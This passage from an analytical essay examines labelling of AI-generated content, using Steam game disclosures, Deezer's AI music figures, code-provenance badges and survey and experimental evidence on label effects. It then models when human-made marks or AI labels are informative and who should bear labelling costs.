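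Valve therefore treats AI as an ordinary programming tool but still wants players to know about AI art and sound. The EU's guidelines similarly exclude source code. A model could write all of a game's code without the game needing a disclosure on Steam, so a missing disclosure never meant that the game was made without any AI.

### How many games disclose AI?

In October 2026, 49.9% of new Steam games disclosed AI-generated content, up from 1.7% in January 2024, according to a community analysis of 63,600 releases (CriticalPixel, 2026, *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases*). Art was the most common use (松本, 2026, *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*).

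The increase is probably real, because Valve narrowed its rule during this period, which should have reduced disclosures. But developers report their own AI use, so part of the rise may come from greater honesty or stricter checks. Valve announced on 3 November 2026 that its reviewers check before release whether a game properly discloses AI, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Some developers presumably still hide their AI use.

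The disclosures also cover very different amounts of AI. The team behind the shooter Arc Raiders discloses only that it "may use" AI-based tools to help create content. The remake of Tomb Raider has an AI disclosure although its studio says people made the final content. The 49.9% therefore includes games that have or may have some AI content, and the share that AI made almost entirely could be far smaller.

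New releases are also only a small part of what Steam sells. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* found a disclosure on 41.0% of the games released so far in 2026, but on only 13.3% of the 141,649 released games it had checked. A player who browses the whole catalogue will therefore mostly see games with no AI disclosure, even though disclosures are common among new releases.

Neither figure measures what people play. Of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched on Steam in one recent month, 83% never had more than ten players at the same time, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. A count of releases therefore consists mostly of games that hardly anyone plays, with or without AI. Popular titles such as Crimson Desert, Arc Raiders and NBA 2K27 also have AI disclosures, so the low player counts don't show that players avoid AI games. AI's share of playing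 time could be higher or lower than its share of releases.

In a GamesIndustry.biz survey reported by PC Gamer, 88.4% of game industry workers wanted Valve to require developers to declare any generative AI use. In an earlier Game Developers Conference survey, 52% of developers said their companies used generative AI tools. The surveys had different respondents, but together they suggest that AI can be common in a workplace where most people still want the public told about it.

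### Programmers who assume AI by default

Premise 2 is most convincing for software. *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, calls it a "safe assumption" that a large portion of developers use AI. It names several famous programmers who now openly work with completely AI-generated code, including the creators of Ruby on Rails and Redis. Yet the post argues for more disclosure, because people still know "shockingly little" about how developers produce their code. If using AI is respectable, developers have less reason to hide it, so some people ask for a label for the same reason that others would drop it.

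The share of programmers who use AI doesn't measure how much code AI writes. Suppose 90 of 100 programmers use AI, all 100 produce the same amount of code, and AI writes a third of each user's code. AI then writes 30% of all the code. If AI wrote all of the users' code, its share would be 90%, but a survey asking programmers whether they use AI would give the same result. A survey of companies is even less precise, because a studio may count as a user even if only one person there uses AI.

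Readers can seldom tell which case applies to a project that a few people maintain in public. Few projects have a stated rule that would help. Hora and Robbes (2026) found 118 AI policies for contributors among 1,000 popular repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

One attempt to fill this gap is qainsights' *Quillx* (first called AIx), a five-level scheme that gives developers a badge for their project's front page.

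| Score | Name | How the code came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verse | A person wrote every line |
| 2 | Prose | A person wrote it, with AI help on repetitive parts |
| 3 | Adapted | AI generated it under human direction, and a person edited it substantially |
| 4 | Ghostwritten | AI wrote it from a person's brief, and the person reviewed it |
| 5 | Lorem Ipsum | AI generated it, and a person accepted and released it |

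When programmers discussed the badge online, one wrote that people should assume AI assistance in every project "unless stated otherwise". On this view, only the first level needs a badge. Someone also pointed to the many AI programming tools as a sign that developers were using them. Another programmer's experience supported the assumption, since AI had "ghostwritten" all of that person's code for the previous 18 months.

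Much of the rest of the discussion was about what the names imply. According to its description, Quillx offers transparency without judgement, but its top level compares human code to poetry and its bottom level is named after the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. One programmer found the comparison very funny, because most hand-written code is full of ugly hacks. Another joked that the scheme might as well call its highest AI level "I drown kittens", and advised neutral names and colours if its designer wanted AI users to take part. Someone else asked why anyone would give hostile readers a reason to dismiss a project without looking at it.

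The critics are right that the scheme mixes a description of who wrote the code with a ranking of how good it is. A developer who thinks AI is a proper tool can't use the badge without seeming to admit a fault. Changing the names would fix this, and the AI levels could stay.

"Assume AI unless stated otherwise" is sensible advice to users even if AI wrote only a minority of projects, because the right assumption depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on how common AI is. Suppose that checking a library takes one hour, and that using an unchecked one leads to ten hours of repairs if AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it. Checking every library then saves time overall if more than one in ten is AI-written and unreviewed.

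Authors can't use a careful user's suspicion as an excuse for staying silent about AI use, because that suspicion is partly a response to authors who don't disclose. Similarly, a pedestrian is wise to assume that some drivers will run a red light, but drivers still have to stop. Authors have a better excuse if users don't care, or if nearly everyone who downloads the code already knows how the author works, as colleagues on the same team might.

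### Half the uploads, a fiftieth of the listening

Wendel (2026), reporting for the streaming service Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, says the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day. On peak days, they make up more than half of all new tracks. They account for only 1–3% of streams.

Even those streams mostly don't come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, usually to collect royalties. If we take the middle of the range for streams and the top figure for fraud, 20 of every 1,000 streams would be of AI tracks, and 17 of those would be fraudulent, leaving three that people listened to.

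AI-made tracks are therefore the norm among uploads on a busy day, but people rarely listen to them. The baseline argument works for a Deezer employee who sorts incoming files, but not for subscribers, who are the people labels are meant for.

Deezer's rules lower the listening figure, though. The company scans incoming music with a detection tool, tags albums it identifies as AI-generated, and keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. It removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Listeners might play more AI music if Deezer recommended it. Deezer also plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from search results, which could lower the figure further.

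Deezer tags only tracks that AI generated completely. A song with a human singer and an AI-written backing could go untagged, so a missing tag means only that Deezer's tool did not identify the whole track as AI-made. Unlike Steam, Deezer does not require uploaders to declare AI use.

Listeners' expectations are closer to the listening figure than to the upload figure. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. The two groups were different, so the figures don't show how many of those polled were wrong, but many probably were.

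The 57% figure is compatible with AI music being very rare. Suppose each track in a person's library has a 0.3% chance of being AI-made, independently of the others. A library of 280 tracks then has a 1 − 0.997²⁸⁰, or about 57%, chance of containing at least one AI track. Tracks in real libraries are not independent, since someone who saves one AI song may well save more by the same "artist". Still, most listeners can have some AI music while nearly everything they hear is human-made.

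Listeners' views also depend on how AI is used. In the poll, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Half expected AI to play a significant part in music creation within ten years, and 80% wanted clear labels on both AI-assisted music and fully AI-generated tracks. So people can expect AI to become common, accept some uses of it, and still want to know when it has been used. Deezer commissioned the poll and sells its detection technology to other companies, so some caution about the exact figures is warranted.

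### Makers and audiences count different things

The two industries give very different answers depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share with AI |
|---|---|
| New games on Steam in October 2026 | 49.9% disclose AI content |
| All released games that GaugeDB checked on Steam | 13.3% disclose AI content |
| New tracks arriving at Deezer on peak days | More than 50% fully AI-generated |
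| Streams on Deezer | 1–3% of fully AI-generated tracks |
| New Deezer subscribers' libraries | Nearly 57% contain at least one such track |

The gap between AI's share of production and its share of consumption should be largest where AI makes work very cheap to produce and audiences concentrate on a few successes. This is true of books, web pages and pictures. If AI wrote 600 of the 1,000 new novels a shop lists, AI is the norm among new novels. But if the other 400 account for 95% of sales, a typical buyer still reads a book by a person.

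Weekly's prediction that all web content will soon be at least partly AI-assisted has the same limitation. It concerns published pages, so a page nobody visits counts as much as a newspaper's front page.

Pictures are also hard to count because people see many of them inside other works. Art is the most common disclosed use of AI on Steam, so one popular game could show AI-made images to millions of people who never visit an image-sharing site. Measuring AI's share of images posted would leave out the images in that game, while measuring its share of images viewed would count each of them many times.

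Audiences learn what to expect mainly from what they see and hear, so AI's share of what they consume is usually a better guide to what they will assume about an unlabelled work than its share of what is produced. The share produced matters more to people who handle every submission, such as the volunteers who review contributions to a software project or the staff who check games for Steam.

### Should labels mark departures from the norm?

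Premise 1 seems natural because many labels mark exceptions. A shop puts a sign on the one damaged chair, not on the others. Electricity supports the premise too, since nearly every modern book, song and game depends on it and nobody wants a label saying so.

Food labelling is a counterexample, because manufacturers list salt and sugar even though they are among the most common ingredients in processed food. Bread usually contains wheat, and many countries still require the packaging to list it. These labels exist because, however common an ingredient is, some buyers want to avoid it or know how much of it a product contains, and they can't find out by looking.

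Workman was right that food can injure people in a way that a song can't, which explains why governments require ingredients lists. But a label can be useful even when health isn't at stake. People want to know whether a jumper is wool or polyester, for example, and polyester is labelled even though it is common.

Unlike sugar, electricity is used to make almost every product, so a notice would not help anyone choose between two novels, and almost nobody would base the choice on it even if it did differ. When buyers do care about something all products share, it may still be labelled. Every refrigerator uses electricity, and many countries require a label that states how much. If AI one day had a part in every game, players might likewise ask how much AI a studio used instead of whether it used any, which would be a reason to grade the labels by amount rather than abolish them.

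A better principle than premise 1 is that a label is useful if works differ in some respect, the difference matters to people, and they can't easily detect it. How common a property is affects only the first condition, and only when nearly all works have the property or nearly none do. An accurate yes-or-no label removes the most uncertainty when half the works have the property. Of the games released on Steam in January 2024, 1.7% disclosed AI, so a complete and accurate tag would have removed about 0.12 bits of uncertainty per game. At the October 2026 share of 49.9%, it would remove almost exactly one bit, the most any yes-or-no label can.

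On this measure, Steam's tag became more useful as AI spread, the reverse of what Sweeney's argument implies. If the share keeps rising past half, the tag will gradually become less useful, falling back to 0.12 bits at 98.3%. A mark on games without AI would remove exactly as much uncertainty as the tag does, whatever the share.

Some labels also serve a purpose that doesn't depend on how common AI use is. TweakTown traces Steam's disclosure to worries about copyright infringement in AI-made art. If a model copied someone's drawings, the artist's claim is just as strong when half the industry uses similar models. A buyer who plans to resell or adapt the art needs a warning more.

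### When frequency would justify a new default

The baseline argument has another gap because it draws a conclusion about unlabelled works from a premise about all works in a field (premise 2). As long as most AI-made works carry a label, most unlabelled works can be human-made even if AI made most works overall.

Suppose that 499 of 1,000 new games disclose AI content, the same share as in October 2026, and that another 100 contain it but don't disclose it. About 60% of the games then contain AI content, so it is the norm in the sense of being common. But of the 501 games without a disclosure, 401 contain no AI content, so a player who presumed that a game without a disclosure contained AI would be wrong four times out of five.

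The presumption that an unlabelled work is AI-made is more likely right than wrong when AI work is so common, or labelling so poor, that unlabelled AI works outnumber human ones. Let *s* be the share of all works that are AI-made and *c* the compliance rate, meaning the share of AI-made works that carry the required label. Unlabelled AI works then make up *s*(1 − *c*) of the total and human works make up 1 − *s*. The first share is larger when *c* is less than 2 − 1/*s*.

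| AI-made share of all works | Unlabelled works are mostly AI-made if compliance is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | No compliance rate is low enough |
| 60% | 33% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 99% |

If AI makes 60% of works, most unlabelled works will be human-made as long as just over a third of AI makers follow the labelling rule. If AI makes 90%, almost nine in ten have to comply, which is a lot to expect from makers filling in a voluntary form on an open forum. If AI made 900 of 1,000 works and 80% of them carried the label, 180 AI works would be unlabelled, against 100 human ones. Readers who assumed an unlabelled work was human-made would usually be wrong, and it would be sensible to mark the 100 human works.

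Frequency is a good reason to change the default if AI-made work is overwhelmingly common and realistic labelling can't keep up with it. The share of AI-made work has to be measured in what the audience encounters, using a definition of "AI-made" that the audience cares about. A figure that counts any use of a spelling checker can reach 99% even if people wrote all of the work. People also have to know about the change, because a new default will mislead anyone who still takes unmarked work to be human-made.

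Older work is another obstacle. GaugeDB's data include more than 61,000 games released by the end of 2022 that have no AI disclosure. If Steam treated a missing mark as a sign of AI, players would have to presume AI in games whose makers could hardly have used it, and many of those makers are no longer around to claim a mark. A store could avoid this by applying the new default only to games released after a certain date, or by marking older ones automatically, as Madhavapeddy suggested for code from before 2022.

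Music streaming is far from meeting these conditions, since nearly everything people play on Deezer is human-made. New games on Steam are closer, but they would need a much higher share of AI content or much worse disclosure. Code is most likely to meet them first, because AI use is widespread, disclosure is patchy and many programmers already read a missing label as a sign of AI. People who download code may take longer than those who write it to learn that a missing label suggests AI.

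## What people infer from labelled and unlabelled work

Some makers will leave off a label they should add, and others will use a mark they aren't entitled to. How much readers can learn from a label or its absence therefore depends on how often this happens and how common AI-made work is.

Suppose that a rule requires AI labels. As before, *s* is the share of all works that AI made and *c* is the compliance rate. If nobody puts an AI label on human-made work, AI made this share of the unlabelled works:

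*s*(1 − *c*) / [*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)]

Suppose instead that makers can mark human-made work. Let *h* be the share of human makers who use the mark and *f* the share of AI makers who use it falsely. People really made this share of the marked works:

*h*(1 − *s*) / [*h*(1 − *s*) + *fs*]

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 works, using illustrative rates: 30% of AI makers add the AI label, 20% of human makers use the human-made mark, and 2% of AI makers use that mark falsely. The 30% is at least plausible, since an audit cited in *Unspectacular Feed* found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes experts identified.

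| Scheme and kind of work | AI makes half of all works | AI makes nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels: labelled works | 150, all AI-made | 270, all AI-made |
| AI labels: unlabelled works | 850, of which 41% are AI-made | 730, of which 86% are AI-made |
| Human-made marks: marked works | 110, of which 91% are human-made | 38, of which 53% are human-made |
| Human-made marks: unmarked works | 890, of which 55% are AI-made | 962, of which 92% are AI-made |

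Under the AI labelling rule, readers can rely on a label but not on its absence. If AI makes half of all works, a missing label lowers the chance that AI made a particular work only from 50% to 41%. Compliance would have to reach 89% for nine in ten unlabelled works to be human-made. If AI makes nine tenths of all works, compliance would have to reach 99% for the same share of unlabelled works to be human-made.

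The human-made mark is fairly reliable when AI makes half of all works, but when AI makes nine tenths, only slightly more than half of the marked works are human-made. If 20% of 100 human makers use the mark and 2% of 900 AI makers use it falsely, there are 20 honest marks and 18 false ones. Even if all 100 human makers used it, 15% of the marked works would still be AI-made. For the mark to be 90% reliable with only 20% of human makers using it, the share of AI makers who use it falsely would have to fall from 2% to about 0.25%.

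The baseline argument supports using human-made marks when AI work is very common, but that is also when a little cheating makes the mark least reliable. Still, someone looking for human-made work would do better with the unreliable mark than with AI labels. If AI makes nine tenths of all works, a work chosen at random has a 10% chance of being human-made, compared with 14% for a work without an AI label and 53% for one with a human-made mark. However, someone who chooses only marked works misses the 80 human-made works whose makers didn't use the mark.

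### What people assume when nothing is labelled

The argument that unlabelled AI work deceives people assumes that they think a person made it, which the evidence only partly supports. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Among those told nothing about its author, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

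Readers of fiction seem more inclined to assume a human author. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 Americans read one of two very short stories, both written by the AI model Claude, and estimate how long the author had spent on it. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 148 minutes when the story carried a human author's name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's. It was 75 minutes when no author was named, so most of those readers probably imagined a human author.

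People can do little more than guess whether an unlabelled news picture is AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, with either a press agency's photograph or a closely matching AI image. When the pictures had no credit or label, 47.2% of those shown the real photograph said it was AI-generated, and 45.8% of those shown the AI image said the same. The question may have prompted some of this suspicion, since it raised the possibility of AI and allowed only "yes" or "no". People who scroll past a news photograph may never wonder whether it is AI-generated.

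Customer reviews avoid that problem because nobody asks the reviewers about AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of these, 4.4% suggested that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books, and lower in the other six categories.

Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did. Conversely, *Beauty Is Human* found that viewers credit people with the art they like. Without labels, people seem to use quality as a clue to origin, which is unfair to human authors who write dull books and benefits anyone who gets good work out of a model.

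The 4.4% is not the share of readers who suspected AI, because Dibia sampled the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, and readers who don't suspect AI have no reason to mention it. Suspicion also doesn't always show in star ratings. The book that drew the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

People's starting assumption that unlabelled work is human-made is therefore too weak to support the deception argument, at least in its simplest form. When asked, many people already allow that a work might be AI-made, but few can tell when it is.

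### How AI labels affect unlabelled work

If some AI works carry labels, people have good reason to trust unlabelled works slightly more, because a smaller share of them are AI-made. Implied authenticity is a problem only if people trust unlabelled works more than the labelling justifies.

Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics. Six had AI-made or AI-altered pictures and six had real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, picked at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

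The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled pictures by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. Yet Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey of more than 5,100 people in five countries, who associated "AI generated" with how content was made and "manipulated" with content that misleads. The German participants may have treated any label as a warning without thinking much about its wording.

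Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about 2 points. The labels could have justified a much larger rise. Labelling three of the six AI pictures left nine unlabelled pictures, only three of which were AI-made. A viewer who knew this, and had nothing else to go on, should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real from 50% to 67%. The comparison is rough because participants did not know the proportions and could judge the pictures by their content, but it provides no evidence that they read too much into a missing label.

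The rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI pictures, and the second figure could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to confirm that the two rises differ. If they do, much of the implied authenticity effect comes from people correctly gaining confidence in real photographs.

These figures also give a rough idea of when partial labelling would backfire. If a label lowers belief in an AI picture by 9.1 points and unlabelled AI pictures gain 1.9 points, the average AI picture loses credibility as long as more than about 17% of them carry labels. At the illustrative compliance rate of 30%, the average loss is 1.4 points. This assumes that unlabelled pictures gain the same amount however many others have labels. Eastwood describes implied authenticity as growing with the amount of labelled content. If so, the gain would be smaller at low compliance,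 and partial labelling would be even less likely to backfire.

Other experiments disagree about the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found it, but Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images because two reactions cancelled out. Labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic by comparison, but also made participants more sceptical in general.

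Labels can also affect whether people believe the claim a picture illustrates. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people about news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. As intended, labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI images. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims paired with labelled AI images.

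In both cases, participants treated the picture's origin as evidence about the claim. Suppose someone posts a real photograph of a flood with a caption that names the wrong city. The photograph correctly has no AI label, but a viewer who has learned to look for labels may take the absence of one as a sign that the caption is true. Better compliance with labelling rules would not prevent this mistake, because the photograph should not have a label. A human-made mark might even encourage the mistake, because an accurate mark would appear beside a false caption.

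### The disclosure penalty

People often think less of a work, or of its maker, once they learn that AI was involved. The size of this disclosure penalty depends heavily on what researchers measure.

The penalty appears most consistently in trust. According to Dibia, Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust because others saw their work practices as less legitimate. The loss occurred whether or not participants had already suspected AI use. This casts some doubt on the hope that the stigma will fade as AI becomes common, although suspecting one person of using AI is not the same as thinking everyone does. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that the loss also occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so makers can't escape the penalty by explaining that the law required the label.

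Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses, which makes the results more representative than those from volunteers. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, and about half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. It also slightly lowered interest in the policy but did not change support for it or general concern about misinformation.

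The accuracy penalty was 0.16 points smaller among participants who first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the technology seem more normal. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty, the penalty may be smaller today.

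Making readers doubt a text helps them if the text is wrong but harms them if it is right. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested both cases with 433 people in China. Participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated common rumours. A red notice that a post was AI-generated had the opposite of its intended effect, lowering the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raising the credibility of the false ones.

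Lin and Zhang's explanation is that people see AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. A simpler explanation is that the notice may simply have made participants less sure of their own judgement. That would have pulled both ratings towards the middle of the scale, because the researchers had used a preliminary test to pick accurate posts that people found believable and false posts that people found doubtful.

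The result for false information comes from a study of only eight posts on two topics, so it needs to be replicated. The result for true information has more support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same loss with images, and in the experiments with 11,044 respondents, AI labels made people less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims were true.

AI labels do not seem to make arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues showed participants policy messages that were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or unlabelled. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label raised support by about one point less than those with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and the difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. Of the participants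 who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

One likely reason is that readers can judge an argument for themselves but often have to take a news report on trust. The experiment also called the AI an expert and used policies that few people have strong views on. Even so, its results give little support to the hope that AI labels will protect voters from persuasive automated messages.

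#### Art, games and social media

Experiments on creative work have produced conflicting results. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers rated the stories on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's name and 4.37 with no name. These differences could all be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest penalty. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such reluctance.

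Other researchers did find a penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) describe a persistent bias against creative work when its makers disclose AI use. Dibia also cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed AI had generated them.

AI labels reduce engagement with social media posts, and more so for emotional posts than for informative ones, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. Michael Wessel, an associate professor at the school, explains that people expect a real person behind an emotional post and find a machine-made one staged. Users react less negatively to posts that AI only enhanced than to posts it generated. A single label for both would therefore expose people who used AI only for editing to some of the negative reaction to fully generated posts.

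Game buyers, in contrast, did not penalise AI work in *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI competed to sell games. Buyers could not tell which games AI had designed. Revealing how far people had taken part in making each game did not change demand, and buyers still preferred the AI games. These results differ sharply from the hostility that Tim Sweeney describes on Steam. Perhaps the buyers in the experiment were judging only the games, while many Steam customers also have views about artists' jobs and the studios that use AI.

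#### Belief matters more than the label

A label can have an effect only if people notice it, and many don't. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 14% of participants could not identify the stated author, although the name appeared directly above a story of about 200 words. Adena and colleagues found worse results for news images, with only 51.6% of people later saying that a clearly labelled AI image was AI-generated.

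The participants in that experiment could also ask for the news outlet's weekly newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% did so in each of the four groups, so neither the AI image nor its label made a measurable difference on average. But people who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, even if they had seen the real photograph.

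Belief was not assigned at random, so the 10 points may overstate its effect. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to suspect AI and less interested in a newsletter. To get around this, Adena and colleagues used the label, which was assigned at random and made some people more likely to believe the image was AI-made. They confirmed that this belief lowers opinions of the outlet, but their estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether it reduces those too.

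If people think less of a work because they believe AI made it, human makers also suffer when their work is mistaken for AI work. A newspaper that never uses AI images will still lose the trust of readers who wrongly suspect its photographs are AI-made, and labelling other people's AI images does little to help the newspaper.

The penalty may also depend on whether people think they are looking at a mixture of AI and human work. Mitrevska and colleagues describe Jakesch and colleagues' earlier experiment with Airbnb host profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed that some profiles were AI-written and others weren't. The penalty might therefore disappear if AI one day has a part in nearly everything. For now, AI labels and human-made marks both remind people that the two kinds of work coexist.

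More detailed labels do not reliably reduce the penalty either. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, news readers preferred detailed disclosures covering human oversight and accountability, but those disclosures lowered their trust and interest in subscribing. The reason for using AI can matter more. People responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said the images protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money.

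### Experiments with human-made marks

Most experiments test AI labels, because those are the labels the law requires. A few also included a human-made mark or something close to one, and these marks brought little benefit to the works that carried them.

Messages credited to a human policy expert were only about one point more persuasive than messages with no named author, and the difference could be due to chance. In the British news experiment, crediting the photograph to its agency and photographer reduced the share of people who thought it was AI-generated only from 47.2% to 42.9%. Readers thought the author of a short story had spent roughly twice as long on it when it carried a human name as when it carried no name, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

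A human-made mark adds little information when people already assume that a person made the work. It should become more informative as that assumption weakens, but its effect may still be small. Many people already suspected that AI was used in the news photograph, and the credit still changed few minds. Perhaps they missed the credit or didn't think it ruled out AI. A "made without AI" mark might work better, but it would still be easy to miss.

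Most readers will not detect a false human-made mark on their own. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, AI wrote all the policy messages, but 89.3% of the people who were told that a human expert had written them believed it. Todasco and Cesare's readers credited a fictitious "J. Taylor" with about two and a half hours of work on a story that Claude had generated. The 2% rate of false marks in the calculation is therefore a serious problem.

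Companies lose goodwill when people learn that they lied about not using AI. In *AI-washing* (2025), participants gave an average rating of 3.39 to companies that truthfully said they used no AI and 2.12 to companies that said the same but secretly used it, a difference of almost one standard deviation. Part of this gap may reflect dislike of AI rather than dislike of lying, since the companies that lied had also used AI. The researchers told participants the truth about each company, but ordinary buyers seldom learn it, so the threat of losing their goodwill deters cheating only if someone else can expose false marks.

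The other concern is that human-made marks might make unmarked work look suspect. None of these experiments tests this directly. Stories with no author's name got the lowest average rating in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, but each participant read only one story, so nobody saw both a marked and an unmarked one. Mitrevska and colleagues' experiment with labelled faces did not measure what people concluded about the unlabelled ones.

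The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, who put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings more. This side effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some headlines as "Verified". Once headlines that passed a check had their own label, a missing warning no longer suggested that a headline had passed one.

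Human-made marks might remove implied authenticity in the same way if they appeared alongside AI labels, and Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend testing this. The result for headlines may not carry over, because a fact-checker can check any headline, while a human-made mark usually depends on the maker applying for it. In a small preliminary study for *Unspectacular Feed*, participants worried that categories for crediting human-made work would be unclear and that people would use the credits strategically.

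None of these experiments compares the two defaults. A direct test would show one group a feed with labels only on AI-made work, and another group the same feed with labels only on human-made work. In both feeds, some labels would be missing or false. The researchers would ask each group who or what made the unlabelled items.

If AI made half of the items and 20% of human makers used a "human-made" mark, people should put the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made at about 55%, up from 50%. If they became much more suspicious than that, the mark would unfairly harm the 80% of human makers who did not use it. If their suspicion rose by only a few points, authors' organisations could promote their marks without doing much harm to writers who have never heard of them.

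## Who should bear the cost of labelling

Every labelling scheme requires someone to pay fees, spend time or lose sales. The law mostly puts this burden on AI companies and their customers, while authors' organisations ask human makers to mark their work. The burden could fall on whoever can label most cheaply, whoever created the need for a label, or whoever gains from it.

AI providers can do part of the labelling very cheaply. Once a company has built a machine-readable mark into its image generator, marking one more picture costs almost nothing. But the company can't know whether its customer published the picture unchanged, painted over it or threw it away. The customer knows, and can usually say so by ticking a box. Human makers can tick a box just as quickly, but convincing a stranger costs them money because they have to show that AI played no part at any stage.

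Sometimes the AI tool can write the label itself. In the discussion of Corbet's patch *coding-assistants* (2026), the Linux developer Konstantin Ryabitsev described teaching a coding agent to attach notes such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]" to its changes. The programmer does almost no extra work, and the note records what the AI was used for.

AI companies and their customers also created most of the need for labels. Before generative AI, a novelist had no reason to certify that a person wrote the book. The Godot user made this argument when asking why people who write their own code should do the extra work. It resembles the principle that a factory should pay to clean up the river it pollutes. The argument is weaker where the audience doesn't care who made a work, because leaving AI-made work unlabelled then misleads nobody about anything that matters to them.

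If buyers pay more for human-made work, human makers gain from a mark and can cover its cost out of the higher price. Publishers of AI work usually lose from a label, while human makers may benefit from AI labels that others pay for. Jeff Layton, a Linux kernel developer, complained that a tag naming the model also gave AI companies free advertising.

| Who | Can label cheaply? | Created the need? | Gains from the label? |
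|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Yes, for hidden marks | Yes, by making imitation cheap | Little, apart from publicity |
| Publisher of AI work | Yes, for visible labels | Yes, if silence misleads people | Usually loses |
| Human maker | Only if people accept an unchecked claim | No | Yes, if buyers prefer human work |

The arguments from cost and cause both support putting the duty on AI providers and publishers, while the argument from benefit supports putting it on human makers. But human makers benefit less than it seems. A novelist who now needs a certificate to be believed, when readers used to believe her without one, is paying only to avoid a loss. The argument from benefit is stronger when the mark earns its user something new, such as a higher price than human-made books used to fetch.

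The person who applies a label need not pay for it. A levy on AI companies, for example, could fund certificates for human authors. That would answer the complaint about fairness, but it would not make the certificates easier to check.

### Will human makers mark their work without being told to?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it. Suppose five novels are 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% human-written, and readers would pay €10, €7.50, €5, €2.50 and nothing for them if they knew. If all five authors stay silent, readers pay the average, €5. The first two authors can earn more by disclosing. Readers then value the three remaining books at an average of €2.50, so the third author discloses too. That leaves an average of €1.25, so the fourth author also discloses. Only the fully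 AI-written novel is still unmarked, and readers can infer from the missing label that AI wrote all of it.

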